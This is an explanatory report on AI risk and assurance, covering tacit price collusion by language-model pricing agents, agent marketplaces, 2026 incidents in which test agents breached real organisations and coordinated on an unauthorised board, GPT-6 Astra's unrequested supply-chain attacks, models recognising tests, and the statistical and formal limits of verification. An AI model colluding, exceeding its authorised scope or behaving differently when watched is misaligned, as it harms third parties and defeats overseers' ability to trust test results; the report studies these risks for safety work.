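The formula suggests that collusion is easiest in experiments with two sellers and should get harder as competitors are added. Fast responses make it easier. If rivals' software responds within a minute, a seller who undercuts them gains only a minute's extra profit, so δ from one round to the next is very close to 1 and even a large group could keep prices up. But real sellers differ in their costs and products and can't always see what a rival charged, which makes an undercutter harder to spot. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars was one reason for the agents' high prices.

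The wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. In the 2024 version, one prompt told the agent never to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. A shop manager might write either prompt without thinking about collusion. This makes it harder to certify a pricing agent before sale, because the prices it sets depend on the customer's wording and on the agent that the rival has bought.

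Earlier experiments had found collusion among simpler programs that used Q-learning, a technique for learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs were less of a practical worry because they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models need no such training and take instructions in ordinary English. They can also collude on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves.

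*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a financial market in which several Q-learning programs traded on private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and all of them earned more as a result. When prices were informative, the threat of retaliation sustained this restraint. If the price moved in a way that suggested a rival had traded too much, the other programs traded heavily themselves. When prices were noisy, the restraint came from poor learning. A program that tried an aggressive trade and had bad luck would stop making such trades for good, and all the programs learned in this way.

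The result with noisy prices matters for safety because an auditor who looked for signs of a coordinated strategy would find none, yet the other traders would still get worse prices. Each program has merely learned badly, and what it learned is profitable because its rivals have the same flaw.

Some evidence comes from a real market, though it is older than language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations as they adopted pricing software. In places with only two stations, profit margins rose when both had adopted it but not when only one had. Because the stations did not say which software they used, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The pattern still fits the experiments well, since keeping a price high takes two programs.

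These experiments don't measure how much AI agents have raised prices in the economy, but the tools for building such agents are available. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint for shopping and merchant agents from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Higher prices are a modest harm compared with others that AI could cause in the economy. The experiments matter more because they show that agents can reach a joint outcome nobody asked for, without communicating and while each follows its instructions.

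### Markets of buying and selling agents

In the pricing experiments, agents act only for sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulation, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop on behalf of consumers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete the purchase. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each consumer wants. They can therefore calculate how far the agents' choices fall short of the best possible ones, which economists can seldom do in a real market.

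The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when the search function gave them ideal results. Performance dropped sharply in larger markets. All the models favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Sellers could manipulate some models more easily than others.

A developer could find this bias by testing a single shopping agent, and might be able to train it away. The effects on the market would be harder to foresee. If fast replies win sales, businesses will pay for speed and cut anything that delays an answer, including human approval of unusual orders. The bias would then make the market more tightly coupled. The simulation didn't measure these effects, and its synthetic consumers couldn't complain or shop elsewhere as real ones would.

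### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems disrupting a real market is older than modern AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reports more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from the securities' prices moments before.

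According to the regulators, the trouble began when a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

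This created a feedback loop. The computers' trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, which gave the computers more contracts to trade among themselves. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, but this time it took about 20 minutes. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

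The fund's program did exactly what its users had set it up to do. They had assumed that volume was a good measure of demand, and other companies' programs made that assumption false within minutes.

People argued over the cause of the crash for years, even with a full record of the trades. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. Investigators of a similar event among AI agents would probably have less evidence, because no exchange keeps a common record of what agents at different firms do.

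### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported the following month that the test involved about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

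OpenAI had relied on the false assumptions that the agents could not communicate with each other and that the test could not affect anyone outside it. It also seems to have relied on noticing if something went wrong. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had more information about its agents than any other company, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible.

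This accident resembles integration risk more closely than any experiment described above does. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the message board, because an agent tested alone has no other agents to write to. If OpenAI had assumed that 1,200 agents would misbehave independently, it would have had no reason to expect 700 of them to attack the same company.

At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. One of the models had also published a harmful software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems. The failed assumption was again about the boundary of the test, because the models should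 have been able to reach only practice targets. In other tests, AI models have tried to get confidential information from websites and have bypassed security controls, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

These cases show that assumptions about containment fail even at companies that specialise in AI and were testing for danger at the time. They don't give a failure rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many tests went as planned and probably also how many accidents nobody has noticed or announced. The incidents may not be independent either. If several companies use the same testing contractor or test software, their accidents may have a common cause.

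It is also hard to say whether ordinary business use is safer or more dangerous than these tests. The test agents were told to attack something, unlike a furniture company's purchasing agent. But hacking tests are supposed to be run by specialists in closed environments, while the furniture company deliberately connects its agent to real accounts and may have nobody who understands it.

No public account up to November 2026 describes a systemic failure caused by AI, meaning the breakdown of a whole market, payment system or other essential service. The cases above harmed only a few organisations. This is reassuring about present systems only to the extent that firms already give agents work where a failure could spread. Central banks have begun to ask how much of this work agents do in finance.

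### What central banks are worried about

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites the summer's accidents as illustrations of how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It warns that common technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together, but finds that the UK financial system has been resilient and that disturbances in one market have had only limited effects on others.

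The Bank's committee on financial stability considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A survey that the Bank published in October with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, found that 80% of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still made. Agents could take actions within set limits at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%. Only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy. The firms that took part may be keener on AI than the rest, and the survey counts every firm equally, regardless of how much money its agents control.

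The committee's main concern is that agents could do damage together even when each works as intended, for example in a bank run. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot pay everyone at once, and a customer who expects others to withdraw has reason to go first. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits before it needs help, and a false rumour leads the owners of 20% to withdraw. If they withdraw evenly over ten days, the bank and its regulator have five days to act. If their AI agents move the money evenly over an hour, the bank and its regulator have half an hour. The bank may fail even though every agent has served its customer well.

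Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same possibility in a speech in Milan on 16 November. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he also warned that traders who rely on AI models could move as a herd, and that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent trying to use their account. TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian report of the speech, adds that he expects similar models to synchronise trades and thinks algorithms could learn to collude without instructions.

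Such warnings are weaker evidence than the experiments and accidents, partly because they are based on them. Barr warns of the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulation, and the Bank of England cites the same incidents that the AI companies disclosed. Treating the warnings as independent evidence would count some of it twice. Central banks know things that outsiders don't, because they supervise financial firms and can demand information from them. Their judgement that agents still play a limited part in critical functions may therefore be stronger evidence than their forecasts, because they can observe how firms use agents now.

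In a survey for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, CNA reports. A year earlier the figure was 30%, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). Respondents pointed to cyberattacks, the complex ways in which AI companies borrow, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. The last two are risks of investing in AI and would exist even if every AI system worked perfectly, so the 87% does not measure only concern about how AI systems behave. The surveys are also small. For the spring edition, staff consulted 20 people, as the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* states, so each answer counted for five percentage points.

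Barr's speech also mixed the two subjects. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* covers his remarks on finance, in which he said he expected the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year. A collapse in AI shares could seriously damage the economy, but it would not be a failure of any AI system, and no assurance of the technology would prevent it.

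The European Central Bank (ECB) has begun to shift its attention from investment in AI to the use of AI. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in November that a year earlier the bank had mainly worried about inflated share prices, but had since added faster adoption of AI, possible cyberattacks and growing debt to its concerns, according to Bentzien's *Vujcic*, a Dow Jones report. He also warned that banks in the euro area depend on a small number of outside suppliers for critical services, especially computer systems. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says this dependence makes operational failures more dangerous. This is the most ordinary form of the common-cause problem, because an outage at one supplier would be enough to disrupt several banks at once, even if the AI did nothing strange.

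Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). She thought it unrealistic to have a person check everything an agent does. In July the Bank noted that firms will have to update their software more often to defend against AI-assisted hackers, and that each update can itself disrupt their operations.

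The Bank is now running its own experiments through Project Logos, which it set up with the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In the project, AI agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market. This could test whether agents built on different models sell at the same time, which neither the leaderboard data nor the two-seller experiments can show. The results will still depend on how closely the simulation resembles a market in which thousands of firms choose their own models, write their own instructions and react to each other.

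## What testing and operating records can guarantee

The most direct way to find out how often an AI system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. These counts can support a guarantee about a product, but only after far more trials than most people expect.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a firm tests an AI agent on 3,000 invoices and it handles every one correctly. The agent may still have a fault that is too rare to have appeared. If it fails on each invoice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run of n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a chance of 5%:

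(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If a firm's agent processes 3,000 test invoices without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A single failure would have raised it to about 1 in 630. If the firm then gives the agent 10 million tasks a day, the clean test is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. The firm would need 30 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The agent completes that many tasks in its first three days of use, but the firm learns from them only if somebody checks the results.

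The 95% is the chance that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail at least once in 3,000 trials. If 100 suppliers each submitted such an agent, about five of the agents would pass the test by completing every trial without a failure. A supplier whose agent doesn't pass can also try again. In 20 attempts, the same agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once, so a buyer needs to know about any attempts the supplier didn't report.

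Drug companies have long had to deal with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how regulators now require it. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the bounds are looser because subgroups contain fewer cases. If only 300 of the invoices were in a foreign currency, the firm can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 for those, no matter how many invoices there were in total.

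*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the people checking the invoices notice only half of the mistakes, the bound doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Whether the test invoices are independent of each other matters even more. If the firm made its 3,000 test invoices by changing the names and amounts on 30 originals, the test may provide little more information than the 30 originals alone, and the bound is then closer to 1 in 10.

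### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing one unit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that neither testing nor any other available evidence could support such a claim before a complex software system went into use. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, calculated how long the testing would take.

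In Butler and Finelli's example, a system could fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, a stricter target. At that rate, a tester running one unit would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

Copies of an AI system are much cheaper than flight computers, and some can run faster than real time. Testing a flight controller can't be sped up much, because it receives ten or more inputs a second. But Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and a computer could test each in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 1.3 years. Many AI systems in offices make roughly one decision a day.

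Someone still has to decide whether each output was right. Looking back after almost 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible. Their doubts were now about the simulation and the program that marks the answers. If that program wrongly passes one answer in a million, it could miss every failure of a system that gets one answer in a million wrong. For a flight controller, engineers can often write the marking program from the laws of motion. For a reply to a customer's complaint, the marker is usually a person or another AI model. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to mark as correct the mistakes they would have made themselves.

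Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that had a 98% chance of failing on an input after programmers removed one bug, and a 0.08% chance after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation-style target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Testing finds the frequent bugs first, so each remaining one takes longer to find. AI developers can't even count on that trend, because retraining a model to correct one fault may introduce another.

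A firm might instead test two systems to a failure rate of 1 in 30,000 each, which takes 90,000 clean trials per system, and have each check the other. Multiplying the rates gives about 1 in 900 million, but as with the lift's two brakes, this is valid only if the systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. The firm would have to test the pair together for about as long as the testing it had hoped to avoid.

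None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers had credited them with one, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000. They had said only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system, the money available and the confidence wanted. They were discouraged that requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The figure for a proposed newer reactor was one in a billion, and the methods for checking it had not improved to match.

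### Driverless cars, the strongest case

In 2016, test driving seemed unlikely to show soon whether driverless cars were as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, put the death rate on American roads at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the roads.

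Kalra and Paddock also found that a claim about injuries would take far less driving to support than one about deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million of those miles with human driving, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported accidents. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower, and its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower. Their follow-up (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026)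 reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims are a second measure. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human benchmark over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo staff took part in both lines of research, which is a reason for caution, though a company can't easily hide insurance claims because other people file them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage figures, because it compares the mix of crash types across all US companies that must report driverless crashes. If intersection crashes fall by more than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the mix is consistent with this. But this method can't show whether a company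 has few crashes or many.

The record still doesn't show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers would. Over 200 million miles, human drivers at the national average would cause about 2.2 deaths. Even if nobody had died in those miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of the same result. The comparison is also rough, because the national average includes motorways and motorcycles.

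Several features of driverless cars make even this much possible. Waymo decides which streets its cars may use and in what weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain, and keeping them narrow makes past miles a good sample of future ones. Crashes are also easy to count because they leave a damaged car, and often a police report and an insurance claim, which the company doesn't write. People have driven trillions of miles, which provides a benchmark for comparison. But Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that people fail to report 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, and an analyst who ignored this would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

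Few other AI products have all these advantages. Fraud detection at a bank comes fairly close, because customers complain about stolen money and the bank has years of earlier records. A client may never find out that an AI legal assistant gave slightly bad advice. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, there is no human accident rate to compare it with.

A good driving record is also evidence mainly about the conditions in which the cars were driven. When a fleet moves to a city with snow and different junctions, insurers have to decide how far the old record applies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses this problem. The company also updates its software, so earlier versions drove most of the miles. Because crashes have mostly happened one at a time, the record contains little information about the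 risk of a bad update that makes every car fail at once.

### Answers that come with a margin of error

Testing normally gives an average failure rate, which doesn't show how reliable a particular answer is. With conformal prediction, a technique that the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the system gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a stated probability.

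Suppose an AI model assigns customs codes to imported goods. A customs broker collects 99 past shipments that the model has never seen and whose correct codes are known. The broker scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct code, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong. The broker uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new shipment, the software lists every code whose score would be at or below that threshold.

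The list will contain the correct code with a probability of at least 90%. If the new shipment is the same sort of thing as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the scores. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

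P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. But a poor model produces long lists, and a list of 40 codes for a crate of lamps is little help to the broker, even if the guarantee holds. Stricter guarantees need more data. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 past shipments, because with fewer the list would have to include every code.

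The probability is an average over shipments. If 80% of shipments are routine and their lists are always right, the lists for the other 20% can be wrong half the time and the average will still be 90%. An importer who deals only in unusual goods would then get a wrong list half the time, even though the guarantee holds.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 shipments is equally likely. This assumption would fail if the new shipment came from a supplier in a new trade or arrived after the government had revised the codes. Such changes, called distribution shift, break the guarantee, but the software will keep printing its lists as before. Exchangeability is harder to maintain with agents, because an agent's actions can change the situations it faces next.

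Statisticians have partial remedies. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This works if the analyst knows how the mix of cases has changed and if the right answer for a given case has stayed the same. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) lengthens the lists of possible answers after a miss and shortens them after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change in ways nobody has modelled. But the method needs the right answer soon after each prediction, and it may make many errors in a row before it adjusts. Such a run of errors could be tolerable in assigning customs codes, but not in deciding whether to shut down a power station.

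### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three treats every clean trial alike, so it ignores near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 500 chance of answering it, or a far smaller one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

Researchers can estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model would respond with a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The researchers look at the largest ones and at how the largest grows as they add queries. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000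 chance. A tester who has seen no failures can still predict that, if the pattern holds, the riskiest of ten million queries will have a 10% chance.

The researchers checked forecasts of this kind against larger samples and found that they could predict several kinds of bad behaviour in samples up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Starting from 10,000 test queries, that would reach 10 million, which is one day's work for the invoice agent in the earlier example. This is better than waiting for failures, but it is a forecast, not a bound, because the pattern may not continue. The tester must also know in advance which behaviour to look for, and the test queries have to resemble the ones that users will send. An attacker who searches for the worst query will find it much sooner than it would come up by chance.

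### What weakens tests of frontier models

Frontier models are hard to test well because people use them for so many things. *Science of Safe AI* notes that testers often lack an adequate measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour their tests cover, and that people may have to label the test data by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby are as sceptical of random testing as they are of red teaming. They add that critical systems need different methods, because putting more effort into everyday methods won't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

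METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, it was about 12 hours. Few industries would accept a 50% success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but if a firm chained ten tasks that each succeeded 80% of the time, with no way to recover from an error, the whole chain would succeed 11% of the time.

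METR fits a curve to its results in which the odds of success rise by a constant factor each time the task gets shorter by a given ratio. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it succeeds on half of tasks that long, and it succeeds on 80% of tasks a fifth as long. Cutting the task length to a fifth then raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. Reliability of 99.9% means odds of 999:1, which takes about five such cuts, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Dividing 12 hours by 5⁵ gives a task length of about 14 seconds. The curve may be badly wrong so far from the data, and an agent that checks its own work could do better. But a buyer who needs 99.9% reliability can learn very little from a 50% horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

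Even the marking of tests is often poor. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers used for years to compare models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty tests make models look worse than they are, the leaked problems make them look better, and the two errors may not cancel. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Such errors may not matter much for ranking models, but an answer key with mistakes in 1% of its entries can't confirm a failure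 rate of 1 in 1,000.

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. A car maker once programmed its emissions software to do this, but a model can do it without being programmed to. In joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, the share of cases in which a model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), presents evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly.

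The rule of three shows roughly how much this matters. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognition is unrelated to how dangerous the task is, then only the unrecognised tests count as trials. If the model recognises 20.6% of 3,000 clean tests, 2,382 remain and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800, which is tolerable. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 remain and the bound is 1 in 10. Testers can detect recognition from what a model writes while it reasons, but the model may recognise tests without writing so, and the true rate could be much higher than the measured one. It is also doubtful that recognition is unrelated to danger, since the tests for the worst behaviour are often the most contrived and so the easiest to recognise.

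### Finding reasons to stop

Most of these weaknesses matter much less when a test finds a failure. One observed failure refutes a claim that something never happens, even if the test was small and unusual, whereas a clean record supports a claim only if the trials were numerous, independent and typical of later use. Tests also need few runs to find common faults. If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of revealing it.

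The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published test results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. The test took place in a simulated network, with the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

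These percentages are not failure rates for the product that customers use, because OpenAI had begun releasing Astra earlier that month with its safeguards on. A model might also have recognised the simulation and treated the attack as harmless, which would make its behaviour worse in the test than in a real network. Even so, the result shows that a capable model can go outside its task without anyone asking it to. In the same sort of test, the newer model did this more than four times as often as the older one, so buyers can't assume that an upgrade is at least as safe as the version they have.

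At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company could make that decision without knowing how often the model would overstep in ordinary use.

If developers retrain a model until it passes the tests it had failed, they may have removed the fault or only taught the model to avoid it on those tests. To find out which, they need new tests that played no part in the training, and they must restart the count of failure-free trials from zero.

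## What can be proved about programs and neural networks

A firm that has tested its agent on millions of invoices still doesn't know how the agent will handle a kind of invoice it didn't test. A mathematical proof can cover every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. Engineers call this formal verification, and they have done it for some important programs and for small neural networks. Mathematicians have also proved that certain kinds of checking are impossible, but writers on AI safety often overstate what those results show.

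### Rice's theorem

The best known of these results is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, such as ever deleting a file. The only exceptions are behavioural properties that all programs have or that none has. The theorem doesn't apply to how the code is written, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

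Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it would ever pay money into an unapproved account. An engineer could use it to find out whether any given calculation finishes or runs for ever. The engineer would write a program that first runs the calculation, sealed off so that it can't make payments itself, and then pays an unapproved account. This program makes the payment exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation finishes.

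Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always determine whether a program will finish. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite. That program would run forever if the check predicted that it would finish, and would stop if the check predicted that it would run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so no program can always predict correctly, and the payment checker can't exist either.

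Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must always give the correct answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program. For example, if a program contains a single payment instruction, and that instruction names an approved account, then the program never pays anyone else. A proof about a longer program takes more work, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

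The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Many compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, already reject code unless they can establish that it never does certain things, such as adding a number to a name. They reject some harmless programs as a result, and programmers rewrite them. A bank could likewise accept only payment software that comes with a proof that it follows the rule. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The bank would sometimes reject safe software, but it would never accept software that broke the rule, provided the checker and the assumptions were sound.

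Real computers have limited memory, so in principle an engineer could avoid the theorem by examining every state a machine can be in. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so a useful proof has to cover enormous numbers of states at once.

### Three recent claims of impossibility

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) adapts Turing's argument to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. In the paper, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

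In the simplest version of the proof, someone asks the system whether a certain program always finishes. When the program runs, it asks the system the same question about itself. If the system answers that the program always finishes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't say that the program finishes, because saying so would make the claim false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. The system itself has to answer "don't know", so a human can solve a problem that the system can't.

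The same trap works on people. Suppose a woman who never gives a wrong answer is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either yes or no would be wrong, so she has to stay silent. An onlooker who trusts her can correctly say that she won't answer no, but this doesn't make the onlooker more intelligent in any useful sense.

The result therefore depends on a definition of AGI under which one contrived failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that retraining it to solve the trick problem doesn't help, because someone can build a new one around the retrained system. They also give a version with a time limit. For any limit, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish in time, but a safe system can't confirm this unless it runs for almost as long as the limit.

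Their definition of safety is also narrow. Under it, a system that answers "don't know" to everything counts as safe, and so does one that answers every question truthfully while stealing its users' money. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. It also extends the result to deciding whether a program ever enters states that someone has listed in advance as harmful. But this is still a limit on what an AI system can certify about other programs, and can't be used to work out how much harm the system does.

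*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) defines safety as compliance with a policy in a single interaction, where the system receives an input and gives an output that either satisfies the policy or doesn't. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain more or less all of them.

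Hasan proves that any fixed, sound system of proof has a limit. For all sufficiently large n, it cannot prove the following statement about any interaction x:

x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

If it could, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print the x it names. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n digits to write down, so for large n the program would be much shorter than n. The complexity of x would then be below n, and the proof system would have proved something false.

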